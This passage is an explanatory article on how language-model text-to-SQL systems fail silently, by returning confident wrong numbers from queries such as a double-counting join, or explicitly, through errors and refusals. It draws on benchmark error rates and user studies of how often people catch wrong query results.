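# Silent and explicit failure when language models query databases: why confident wrong answers are more dangerous than refusals

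## Asking a database questions through a language model, and the two ways it fails

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language of relational databases. Researchers worked on it for decades, and large language models have now made it good enough to sell. Microsoft offers a "data agent" on Fabric, its data platform, and the cloud database company Snowflake offers Cortex Analyst. A sales manager can type a question and get back a sentence with a number in it, without reading or writing any SQL. Sometimes the system returns a wrong number or no number. People who build or evaluate these systems need to know how much worse a confident wrong number is than no number, and how to make wrong numbers rarer without leaving too many good questions unanswered.

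### Tables, schemas and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data, according to PostgreSQL's *Concepts* page. Suppose a small shop keeps two tables. The first, `orders`, has one row per order:

| order_id | total |
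|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

The second, `order_lines`, has one row for each product on an order, so order 1 takes up three rows and order 2 takes up one:

| line_id | order_id | product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Shelf |
| 2 | 1 | Mirror |
| 3 | 1 | Lamp |
| 4 | 2 | Lamp |

The `order_id` column links each line to its order. A schema is the list of a database's tables, columns, types and declared links. A reader can learn from this shop's schema that `total` is a number, but not that it is in dollars, whether it includes tax, or whether the shop counts a cancelled order as a sale. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* documentation says that generic AI tools often struggle when given only a schema because it lacks business definitions and rules for calculating measures.

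An SQL query describes the result that somebody wants, and the database works out how to produce it. To add up all the orders, one line is enough:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;
```

The database adds up the `total` column across all rows and returns 150. Longer queries filter rows, group them, or join two tables by placing each row of one beside the matching rows of the other.

### From the question to the answer

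Suppose the shop's manager asks, "What do our orders come to in total?" *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes a system for querying Chicago's public crime records. The simpler version of that system runs four steps in sequence, and the manager's question can go through the same steps.

1. A program reads the table definitions from the live database.
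2. The language model receives the question, the schema and some instructions, and writes a query. It works mostly from the names and types of columns. The Chicago database has more than 8.6 million incident records, far too many to put in front of a model.
3. The database runs the query as written and returns rows, here a single row containing 150.
4. A further call to the model turns the rows into a sentence: "Your orders come to $150 in total."

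The database in step 3 will reject a query that breaks the grammar of SQL or names a column that does not exist. But it does not have the manager's question, so it cannot check whether the query matches it. A valid query for the wrong quantity therefore runs without an error.

Most working systems add to these steps. The fuller Chicago version first applies a keyword rule that rejects questions that look unrelated to the data. After the model writes a query, the system checks it with the database command EXPLAIN, which plans a query without running it, and passes any error back to the model for another try. After three failed attempts, the system shows the user a fixed message asking for a rephrased question. Microsoft documents a similar sequence for its Fabric agent, which chooses among as many as five data sources, reads only the parts of the schema that the user has permission to see,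 rewords the question, generates a query, validates it and runs it. The validation checks that the query is well formed and complies with security and content policies, so a query that adds up the wrong column can still pass.

The last step, writing the answer, can go wrong by itself. In one of the Chicago runs, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the written answer gave 2,158,806. The SQL and its result were correct, but the user reads only the written answer.

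### What can come back

The system can respond to the manager's question in five ways. It may return the correct $150. It may return a wrong number, such as $350, if the query joins the two tables before adding and so counts order 1 once for each of its three lines. It may show an error message if the model wrote `amount` for a column named `total`. It may refuse, with a reply like "I can't answer that from this data." Or it may ask a clarifying question.

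The right response depends on the question. "What do our orders come to in total?" has one reasonable reading, and the tables contain the data to answer it. "How big is our average order?" is ambiguous because "big" could refer to the order's value ($75) or its number of lines (two). "How much profit did we make?" is unanswerable because neither table contains costs.

| Response | Clear question: total of all orders | Ambiguous question: size of the average order | Unanswerable question: profit |
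|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Correct if it is $150, otherwise a silent failure | Right for one reading, wrong for the other | Silent failure |
| An error message | Explicit failure | Explicit failure | No false number, but no reason either |
| A refusal | Needless, so an explicit failure | Explicit failure, since one question back would have settled it | Correct |
| A clarifying question | Needless delay | Correct | Misleading, since no reply can supply the missing costs |

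Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, builds a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) on a similar idea, in which each question has a required behaviour: answer, clarify, abstain or refuse. Lee uses "refuse" for forbidden requests, such as instructions to change the data, and "abstain" for cases where the data are insufficient. Other writers use the two words interchangeably. Below, "refusal" means any case where the system declines to answer.

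Products differ in how they handle the ambiguous column of the table. According to Snowflake's own comparison, Cortex Analyst returns suggestions and leaves the user to rephrase, while the newer Cortex Agents ask a clarifying question in the conversation.

### Silent and explicit failure

A silent failure is a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. An explicit failure is an error message or a refusal in response to an answerable question. The $350 answer is a silent failure. The message about the missing `amount` column is an explicit failure, and so is "I can't answer that" when one line of SQL would have answered the question.

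In text-to-SQL, a "silent" failure gives the user a wrong answer without a warning. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for plausible queries that run but have the wrong meaning, and contrasts them with "explicit abstentions", which alert the user that something failed. Engineers of dependable computer systems have also used "silent failure" to mean nearly the opposite, a machine that stops delivering anything.

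Whether an error is visible also depends on who receives the answer. An analyst who reads the SQL behind the $350 may spot the join, but the manager cannot, even with the query printed under the answer. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, points out that when users never see the query, wrong answers have believable magnitudes and come in the same format and confident wording as right ones. Wu extends the point to software that fetches a figure and acts on it, which is even less likely than the manager to detect an error. Since a system can fail silently for one audience and visibly for another, an evaluator has to choose the audience before counting failures, and the sensible default is someone who sees only the final reply.

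A refusal is correct if no query over the data could produce the answer, and needless if the system could have answered correctly. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this problem, counts declining an infeasible question as desirable and declining a feasible one as neutral, a loss of usefulness but no harm. Similarly, under the definitions above, a needless refusal is an explicit failure and a correct refusal is not a failure.

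Telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones requires knowledge of the database, because questions can be unanswerable in several ways. For a database about orchestras, Lee and colleagues include a question about which orchestra has the most members, though no column records membership. Another asks what aircraft a conductor owns. Others ask for analysis that SQL can't do, such as finding the features that most influence attendance, or for general knowledge about the benefits of diversity in an orchestra. The riskiest questions ask about a missing column that resembles an existing one. For example, a database of dog kennels has an `age` column for the dogs but none for the staff. Asked for the average age of the staff, a model can average the dogs' ages instead and return a number that may or may not be plausible for a person.

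An ambiguous question answered without comment is harder to classify. If the manager wanted the average number of lines and got $75, the dollar sign shows the mistake. Often there is no such clue, as when two definitions of revenue both produce dollar amounts. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) calls this a "silent choice", meaning that the system chooses an interpretation without telling the user. The paper also notes that checks for wrong SQL miss such cases because the query is correct for one interpretation. For a user who meant the other, it is still a silent failure. It helps if the system states its interpretation, as Snowflake's service does in a sample conversation in its documentation. The reply opens with "We interpreted your question as", which gives the user a chance to object.

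### Borderline cases

Suppose the manager asks how many order lines were for lamps, and the model writes the condition `product = 'lamp'`, but the table contains `Lamp` with a capital letter. On a database that distinguishes upper from lower case, no row matches and the count is 0, although the true count is 2. According to PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* page, a sum over no rows instead returns null, SQL's marker for a missing value, which the `coalesce` function can replace with zero. In both cases the manager may read "0", the same result they would see if the shop had sold no lamps.

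A zero can be a correct answer, but a false zero is a silent failure. The reply "No product matched the name 'lamp'" would make the failure explicit, because the manager could see what to question. *MCI-SQL* (2026), a method for generating and correcting queries, treats null results, empty results and zero counts as warning signs, separate from execution errors, and sends the query back to the model for another look. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a zero as proof of a mistake. The failure is worse when the query crashes and the last step reports that there were no results. Rao and colleagues' rules give that reply the lowest mark on their five-point scale for written answers.

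A table can be partly right. Microsoft caps its agent's replies at 25 rows and 25 columns, and warns that the system may answer a follow-up question from the shortened list. In the Chicago system, the step that writes the answer receives only the first ten rows. Presenting 25 of 400 orders as all the orders is a silent failure, even though every row is accurate, but labelling them "the first 25 of 400 orders" lets the reader see that the answer is incomplete. Evaluators disagree about smaller defects. Lee counts an extra column as a wrong answer, reasoning that someone reading the second column would take away the wrong number. Rao and colleagues have another language model judge whether such a result is equivalent to the reference.

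A wrong number is still a silent failure when the small print below it reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important results." The same notice appears under both the $150 and the $350, so it doesn't help the manager tell them apart. Wu makes the same objection to a hypothetical system that is right 85 percent of the time but cannot indicate which 85 percent. A warning about the particular answer, such as "this total may count some orders more than once," gives the manager something to check, though its usefulness depends on how often it also appears on correct answers. The scoring rubric of *PremiseSQL* (2026), a benchmark of defective questions, gives a middle grade to a related half-measure, in which the system partly abstains but still writes the SQL.

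### Semantic layers, gold queries and execution accuracy

A semantic layer is a set of definitions, written out or coded, of what each business measure means and how to compute it. For the shop, it might define order revenue as the sum of `orders.total`, counting each order once and leaving out cancelled orders. Snowflake's version is a text file that resembles a schema but adds details such as descriptive names and synonyms. The definitions can also expose ambiguity. The layer in Lee's system defines two revenue measures, so a program can establish that "revenue" is ambiguous by looking the word up, without relying on a model's judgment.

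A gold query is the reference SQL that a benchmark treats as correct for a question. Execution accuracy, the usual score in the field, is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query. Alrashed and colleagues describe how this score can be too high or too low. It can be too high because the comparison runs on a single database, where a wrong query may return the right result by luck. For example, if the question is how many of the shop's orders include a lamp, a query that counts all orders returns 2, which happens to be right. The score can also be too low, because people make mistakes when they write gold queries. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a gold query for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward that searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case. The database has both names with capitals, so the gold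 query returns an empty table, and a model that finds the phone number gets no credit.

Execution accuracy has another limit that matters more here. Unanswerable questions have no gold query, so a benchmark based on matching results has to leave them out. On the remaining questions, it counts a wrong answer of $350 and a reply of "I can't answer that" equally as misses.

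## How a query that runs without error returns a wrong number

When the shop manager gets $350 instead of $150, the database has run the query exactly as written, and the query has passed every check the database makes.

### What the database checks

Before a database runs a query, it checks grammar, names, types and permissions. The words and symbols must stand in a legal order. Every table and column in the query must exist. Operations must suit the data, so PostgreSQL will not add up a column of product names. And the account that sends the query must have the right to read those tables. Suppose the model guesses a column name:

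```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;
```

PostgreSQL stops with the message `column "amount" does not exist`. The manager gets no total, but no false total either.

The database does not check whether a query matches the user's question. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for the students who have no friends. The correct query uses `EXCEPT`, which keeps the rows of one list that do not appear in another. The generated query uses `INTERSECT`, which keeps the rows that appear in both, so it returns the students who do have friends. Both queries are valid SQL and return a list of students.

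The same mistake can also fail silently on one database and explicitly on another, because some databases are stricter. SQLite, the small database engine on which the best-known text-to-SQL benchmarks run, lets a query compare a column with a subquery that returns several values. *SQLens* (2025), a system for finding errors in generated SQL, points out that SQLite then uses only the first value. PostgreSQL stops with an error instead.

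### Double counting, row by row

The query behind the $350 joins the shop's two tables before it adds:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders
JOIN order_lines ON order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id;
```

The join produces one row for every match between an order and a line. Order 1 has three lines, so its total appears three times:

| order_id | total | line_id | product |
|---|---|---|---|
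| 1 | 100 | 1 | Shelf |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | Mirror |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | Lamp |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | Lamp |

`SUM` then adds 100 + 100 + 100 + 50 and returns 350. The query counts each order's total once per line. The result would be correct if every order had exactly one line, so a developer who tested the query only on such orders would see nothing wrong.

The same join affects other calculations differently. The average order comes out at $87.50 (350 divided by four rows) instead of $75, which is close enough to seem plausible. A count of orders returns 4 instead of 2. The largest order is still $100, because repeating a row does not change the maximum.

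The manager's question did not need the second table at all, but many questions do. To total the orders that include a shelf or a mirror, the query has to look at the lines. Order 1 matches twice, and a plain join returns $200 instead of $100. A tempting repair is `SUM(DISTINCT total)`, which adds each different value once. It gives the right answer here, but if two separate orders came to $100 each, it would drop one of them. It is safer to pick out the orders first and add afterwards:

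```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM order_lines
                   WHERE product IN ('Shelf', 'Mirror'));
```

A join can also link the wrong columns. In a banking example from *SQLens*, a query matches `client_id` to `account_id`. Both columns hold whole numbers, so the database pairs each client with whichever account happens to have the same number and counts the results.

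### Errors that the schema cannot prevent

A careful reader of the schema could spot the double counting, because the tables show that an order can have several lines. Other errors come from not knowing facts that no schema contains. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work at the semantic-layer software company Cube, describe useful examples in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026). They put 100 questions about Contoso, Microsoft's sample database for an imaginary retailer, to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With only the schema, the models got about half the questions right, and a short document of business definitions raised that to about two thirds. The examples come from questions that a model got right only with the document, so they show errors that definitions can prevent. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of error occurred.

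In the simplest case, the query reads the wrong table. Contoso, a retailer, has one table for online sales and another for sales across several channels. By its convention, "sales" without further detail means online sales. The schema doesn't record this convention, and without the definitions the models queried the wrong table. Either table produces a believable dollar total.

Adding up stock levels across dates causes a much larger error. Contoso's inventory table has one row per product, store and day, with the quantity on hand that day. A product with 10 units on the shelf for three days has three rows of 10, and adding them gives 30 units when the store only ever had 10. The models frequently summed the quantity over all dates and got results about 1,000 times too large. The sales data run from 2007 to 2009, and three years of daily counts would account for that factor. The correct query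 takes the latest row for each product and store. A stock manager would probably notice such a large total, but a chart of each store's share of the stock would look normal because the inflation largely cancels out. The chart would reflect average stock over three years instead of current stock.

A missing filter is harder to see. Suppose the shop adds a `status` column and marks order 2 as cancelled. If the shop excludes cancelled orders from revenue, the right answer is now $100, but a query without the filter still returns $150. A model can also add a filter that nobody asked for. *FALCON* (2026), which classifies errors in generated queries, describes a request for all the employees in a department where the model's query included only those with `status = 'active'`. It calls this an acceptable variation with no meaningful effect on what the user needed. That seems too generous, because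 a manager who wants a full list, including people on leave, gets a shorter one with no notice that anyone is missing.

Some columns contain codes that look like ordinary data. In Contoso, a promotion key of 1 means "No Discount", and a query about discount amounts has to exclude those rows. The column that marks working days contains the words "WorkDay" and "WeekEnd", so a filter for "Yes" runs but matches no rows. Codes for missing data can also produce wrong results. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a benchmark's human-written reference query for the range of basketball players' body mass index, in which missing heights and weights corrupted both ends of the range. For example, if a table records an unknown weight as 0, the lowest index is 0.

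Relative dates cause errors when the data are old. The Contoso data end on 31 December 2009, but the models calculated "last quarter" from today's date, so their queries returned nothing. An empty result at least looks odd, unless the system presents it as a zero. A database only three weeks behind would be more misleading, because the query would find most of the quarter and return a total that is somewhat low.

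A model may also have to guess which formula to use. Contoso defines its return rate as all units returned divided by all units sold. Suppose customers buy 2 units of one product and 98 of another, and return one of each. The return rate is 2 percent. A query that averages the two products' rates gives about 25.5 percent, and a reader who sees only "average return rate" cannot tell which calculation produced the number. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found similar approximations for gross margin, inventory turnover and growth at comparable stores.

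When a term has two definitions, a query can be correct under one and wrong under the other. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a business with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order worth $50. Revenue is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it. Running both queries and comparing the results will not always expose the difference. If nobody has entered the pending amount yet, SQL's `SUM` skips the missing value and both queries return $100. The results differ only once someone enters the amount. To see how common such hidden differences are, Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of competing queries from AmbiQT, a benchmark of ambiguous questions, and swapped two values in one column. In 424 pairs, the two queries returned the same result before the swap and different results after it.

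Finally, a model may use a close substitute for data that the database lacks. Suppose a hospital table lists operations and has a column, `mortality_status`, that records whether the patient died during surgery. A doctor asks for the one-year mortality rate after heart transplants, which the table can't provide because it has no follow-up data. The model divides the deaths in surgery by the number of transplants and reports a one-year mortality rate of 4 percent. The true rate can't be lower and is probably higher, because the calculation misses everyone who died after leaving the operating room. *FALCON* gives two smaller examples. One query uses the bonus column to answer a question about salary, since both hold amounts of pay. Another turns "rated higher than average" into "rated above 4", which is wrong wherever the average is not 4.

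### A classification of 31 errors

The classes above group errors by cause. Liu and colleagues instead group them by the part of the SQL that is wrong, in nine categories with 31 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Wrong, superfluous or missing column | The query returns superheroes' hero names when the question asks for their full names |
| Table | Wrong, superfluous or missing table; wrong join condition; wrong join type | A list of all students leaves out those who have taken no courses |
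| Value | Wrong value; wrong data format | The query looks for "01/01/23" where the database stores "2023-01-01" |
| Operator | Wrong comparison; wrong logical operator | "More than 30" stands in for "30 or more" |
| Condition | Stated condition missing, wrong or superfluous; implied condition missing | The query filters by the computer science department when the question names the Database course |
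| Function | Aggregate, window, date and time, conversion, mathematical, string or conditional function | The query skips the rounding that the question asks for |
| Clause | Missing or superfluous clause | A "top five" query does not sort its rows |
| Subquery | Missing subquery; mismatched subquery; partial query | The query returns a student's ID and course count when the question asks for the name |
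| Other | `DISTINCT`; sort direction; everything else | The query sorts from lowest to highest and returns the bottom four teams as the top four |

The dataset has 2,018 examples, 1,019 correct queries and 999 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues started from BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions over realistic databases, and removed faulty gold queries and ambiguous questions. They then generated queries with three text-to-SQL systems, and two doctoral students independently labelled the errors in queries whose results did not match those of the gold queries. The students' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Errors in columns and tables were the most frequent. The researchers put queries that crashed in a separate class of syntax errors, so all 999 wrong examples ran.

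Double counting in the shop would fall under "superfluous table", and the search for last quarter's sales under "date and time". The scheme has no natural category for a term with two definitions, because the annotators had dealt with ambiguous questions beforehand. It also has none for substituting other data when the right data are missing, because every BIRD question has a gold query, which presumes that the data exist. Error counts from BIRD and similar benchmarks therefore give little evidence of how often either problem occurs in practice.

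Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the errors by reading the question, the schema and the query. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged on average 75 percent of the queries correctly, where guessing would get about half. They did far worse at naming the error. None identified a single wrong join type, and the best recognised 7 percent of the errors with `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates. A model that reads the SQL can therefore still miss an error that leaves the query looking normal.

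### How many wrong queries run

The share of failures that are silent depends on the database and on what the model knows about it. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) has 550 questions for Oracle databases of three sizes, with about 10, 50 and 170 tables. On the smallest databases, GPT-4o received hints about the schema and answered 95 questions. Oracle ran 94 of the queries without an error, and 75 returned the same result as the gold query, so 19 of the 20 failures were silent.

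On the larger databases, more queries crashed. Over all 550 questions, 182 of GPT-4o's 243 failures ran, or 75 percent. Mishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without any schema and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the hints. Their published rates give these totals:

| Model and prompt | Correct result | Wrong result | Error or no query | Share of failures that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without schema | 239 | 75 | 236 | 24% |
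| GPT-4o with schema hints | 307 | 182 | 61 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with schema hints | 357 | 119 | 74 | 62% |

The hints gave GPT-4o 68 more correct answers and 107 more silent failures. Without the schema, the model had to guess at table and column names, and Oracle rejected most of the bad guesses. With the right names in front of it, the model wrote queries that ran, and many of them computed the wrong thing. A developer who tracks only error messages would see a 74 percent drop in failures and miss the rise in wrong answers. (Mishra and colleagues also report a "silent divergence" rate, which measures something else. Their automated version mostly flags queries that return the correct result but differ in wording from the gold query.)

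*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes the same shift, also on Oracle. Supplying the live schema removed nearly all of an estimated 469 failures caused by wrong or invented names. That left 13 queries that failed to execute and 174 that ran but returned the wrong result. By the paper's estimate, 60 to 70 percent of those 174 grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level, as the shop's query did when it added each order's total once per line.

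People who write about this problem often quote a much higher share. *Naive Text-to-SQL Failure Modes*, an online summary, states that about 97 percent of wrong SQL from language models runs without error and returns plausible numbers. The figure comes from *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only 3 percent of incorrect queries in its pilot experiments raised a warning when they ran. In the paper's later results, GPT-4o answered 55.87 percent of BIRD's 1,534 development questions correctly, which leaves 677 wrong queries. A checker that relied on execution errors caught 2.95 percent of those, or 20 queries.

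The 3 percent represents 20 queries that one model wrote for one benchmark, run on SQLite. Hong and colleagues did not measure whether the other 97 percent looked plausible. That group includes believable numbers, empty tables, absurd totals, and some correct answers that were marked wrong because the gold queries were faulty.

Results from other tests on similar benchmarks are close to it. Liu and colleagues examined 667 errors on BIRD by an older model, CodeS, and found that 658 were errors of meaning, as were 168 of 170 on Spider, an easier benchmark. Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, sorted 153 failures on BIRD by hand and found that only 3.3 percent involved invalid, empty or malformed SQL.

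The agreement may be due in good part to the use of SQLite, which models handle well and which accepts doubtful SQL. *UNIQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) adapted BIRD's 1,534 development questions to 16 dialects, the versions of SQL that different databases use, and sorted Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures on each by type. Syntax errors and unsupported functions made up 0.65 percent of its failures on SQLite and 2 percent on PostgreSQL, but 56 and 57 percent on the less common Druid and Teradata. These figures leave out some queries that crash, because *UNIQL* puts wrong column names, which also raise errors, in another category. Still, they vary too much for a single figure to describe all databases. Even on Druid, about 400 of the 1,534 questions failed for reasons other than syntax and unsupported functions.

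Some silent failures are nearly harmless. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) analysed 930 BIRD translations that counted as incorrect. In 627 of them, the output contained the expected data plus at least one unnecessary column, usually only one. A person reading the table can usually ignore an extra column, but a system that turns the table into one sentence might report the wrong column.

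### What newer models still get wrong

Gao and colleagues found that on SQLite, where syntax is hardly a problem, 46 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures involved values and filters, such as missing conditions, wrong boundaries and mishandled missing data. Another 29 percent involved the wrong table, column or join, and 25 percent were errors in logic, such as grouping or ranking. The model often gave the query the right overall structure but got one of these details wrong.

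*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared three OpenAI models: o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026). Each worked as a coding agent, which can explore the data and run several queries before it answers. On one of the two benchmarks, a set of multi-step business tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was over 35 percentage points higher than o3's. On the other, it did about as well as queries written by experts. Each newer model had fewer failures from running commands or tools. Over 60 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misreading the task, using an invalid stand-in for the requested measure, choosing the wrong data source or column, or mismatching names and keys. GPT-5.6 Sol classified these failures itself, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

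Patel and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come mostly from a lack of knowledge about the particular database, which better reasoning will not supply. Mitra and colleagues' hand count supports this, with 65 percent of failures in linking the question to the right columns, values and joins and 32 percent in the operations. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports instead that the model often found the right tables and columns but failed on ratios, grouping, ranking and nested queries. Accuracy was 48 percent for questions that needed no join and 45 percent for those that needed three or more, so finding a path through the tables was not the main difficulty. The studies used different models and separated the two kinds of error differently. A query that averages the wrong rows, for example, runs without error and could count as either a misunderstanding of the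 data or a faulty calculation.

A model that can explore the database can find some of the missing knowledge. The models in the Contoso test each wrote a single query without looking at any rows. An agent that first looks up the latest date in the sales table will find that the data stop in 2009, and one that opens the promotions table may find that key 1 means "No Discount". But even thorough exploring may not reveal that the retailer's staff say "sales" when they mean online sales, unless one of them has written it down.

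## Deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal

A wrong number does little harm if somebody notices it in time. A manager who reads $350 but remembers taking in about $150 loses a minute and asks again. A manager who doesn't remember may order stock or file a tax return based on the wrong figure. The harm from wrong answers therefore depends heavily on how often people catch them, which several research groups have tested.

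### How often people notice

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) tested 20 data professionals and graduate students who could read SQL. Each participant answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about which columns to use. Ten wrote queries by hand in Snowflake's editor. The other ten used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, which showed its query beside the question and let them edit it or ask for another before submitting.

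The tool's users finished each question about 31 percent faster, but only 46 percent of their submissions were correct, against 64 percent for people writing SQL by hand. The accuracy gap could be chance in so small a group (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one session in which the tool kept timing out. Of the tool users' 65 wrong submissions, 34 ran normally and returned a plausible, non-empty result. The same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong submissions from people writing by hand, so people miss this kind of error in their own SQL too.

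One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. All four could read SQL and had the short query on screen.

Eleven participants also spoke their thoughts aloud clearly enough for analysis. When users of the tool said something positive during a task, such as that the query looked right, their final answer was wrong in 10 of 23 cases. Confusion was a more useful sign, since they got 31 percent of tasks right when they voiced it and 67 percent when they didn't. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a company can't measure its silent failures by waiting for complaints, because satisfied users may have wrong answers.

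*An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined how people repair wrong queries, and *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes the work at greater length. The 26 participants, who ranged from SQL novices to experienced users, received generated queries that were all wrong. They had 45 minutes to correct as many as they could and got through 22 on average. For each query they had either the SQL and its result alone or one of three aids: a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot that asked about doubtful parts.

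With no aid, participants repaired 55 percent of the queries. They repaired 56 percent with the steps, 60 percent with the diagram and 53 percent with the chatbot, differences that chance could easily explain. Overall, more than four in ten queries stayed wrong, even though the session was devoted entirely to fixing them. Success fell from 73 percent on easy queries to 30 percent on hard ones. Participants probably noticed a larger share of the errors than they repaired, since some will have noticed an error they couldn't fix.

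### Aids that expose errors and aids that build trust

The step-by-step aid in that experiment was a rebuilt version of Narechania and colleagues' *DIY* (2021), an interface for people who don't know SQL. It shows which words in the question the system matched to which parts of the query, explains the query in steps, and runs it on a small sample of relevant rows. Users can then work out the answer on the sample themselves and compare it with the query's result. In the shop example, they could add the two orders, 100 and 50, and see that 350 is wrong. Narechania and colleagues watched 12 people use the interface and saw benefits, though Ipeirotis and Zheng note that some participants struggled with the explanations of joins, the operation that causes the double counting.

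Half of the 26 participants in the repair experiment ranked the steps as the most useful of the four options, and nobody ranked them last. Most found the steps effective for locating the wrong part of a query, but half found them useless for repairing it, partly because the menus let users swap one column for another but not add or remove a clause. For silent failures, locating the error provides most of the benefit, because a user who knows that the number is wrong won't act on it, even if they can't get the right one. Sixteen participants ranked the chatbot last. It often introduced new errors. For example, when one participant asked it to change the output column, it also changed the join.

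*SQLucid* (2024) reports a better result for a tool that explains each step of the query in ordinary language, highlights the matching data, shows the rows that remain after each step, and lets the user correct a step by rewriting its description. Thirty people at a university, half of whom had never used SQL, tried it alongside rebuilt versions of *DIY* and MISP, a system that asks the user multiple-choice questions. All three ran on the same older model, which got about half the queries right at first. Participants had ten minutes to work on eight tasks with each tool.

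| Tool | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.42 |

Participants could skip a task, so when they completed one with a wrong result, they had presumably accepted it as right. There were about 1.3 wrong results per session with MISP, 1.8 with DIY and 1.0 with SQLucid. DIY's users were more confident than MISP's and had a higher share of correct results, but they accepted more wrong ones because they finished more tasks.

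A follow-up with eight people removed features one at a time. Accuracy was 81.6 percent with the written steps alone and 84.3 percent with both the highlighting and the rows added. People also worked faster with the additions, finishing 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9, and felt more confident. Most of the protection against errors seems to have come from the written steps and the ability to edit them.

Written explanations can also make people worse at catching errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw a chatbot's answer before giving their own. The researchers controlled whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. When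 the chatbot was wrong and gave only its answer, people agreed with it 78.2 percent of the time. Adding an explanation raised that to 82.8 percent, while adding sources lowered it to 68.2 percent. Explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers too, raising agreement from 67.2 to 78.2 percent. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

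The sources helped mainly the people who opened them, and 189 of the 308 people never did. People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't).

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to the work of checking a table of results. Its 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, of which 30 percent were wrong on average. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant passages, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The average accuracy of the three groups was similar, at 86, 83 and 81 percent, but they made different mistakes. The published accuracy and acceptance rates are enough to work out roughly how many errors each group caught:

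| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Trust in the AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% | 4.3 |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% | 5.4 |

People given the explanation were the fastest and most trusting, and they missed more than half of the errors. This didn't show in their overall accuracy because they also rejected very few right answers. The participants were not experts and had no stake in the data, so professional analysts might do better. But the participants knew that their only task was to check answers, which is rarely true of a manager reading a sales figure.

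The explanations in *SQLucid* probably helped because a program translates each part of the SQL into words by fixed rules. In the paper's worked example, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022, and one step reads "Keep the records where month is January," so anyone can see that February and March are missing. The explanations in the other two experiments came from a model instructed to justify the answer, so they mostly gave reasons to believe it. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation on the same queries, but a builder has good reason to show what the query did and leave out arguments that the result is right.

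The same reasoning applies to a restated question. "Order totals, added once for every product line" would expose the shop's double counting. "The total value of your orders" would hide it. The second restatement paraphrases the manager's question and so matches what the manager meant, whatever the query computed. To be any use as a check on the result, the restatement has to come from the SQL. (Asking the user to confirm a reading before the query runs is a different safeguard, since it settles the question and leaves the SQL unchecked.)

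### When a program receives the number

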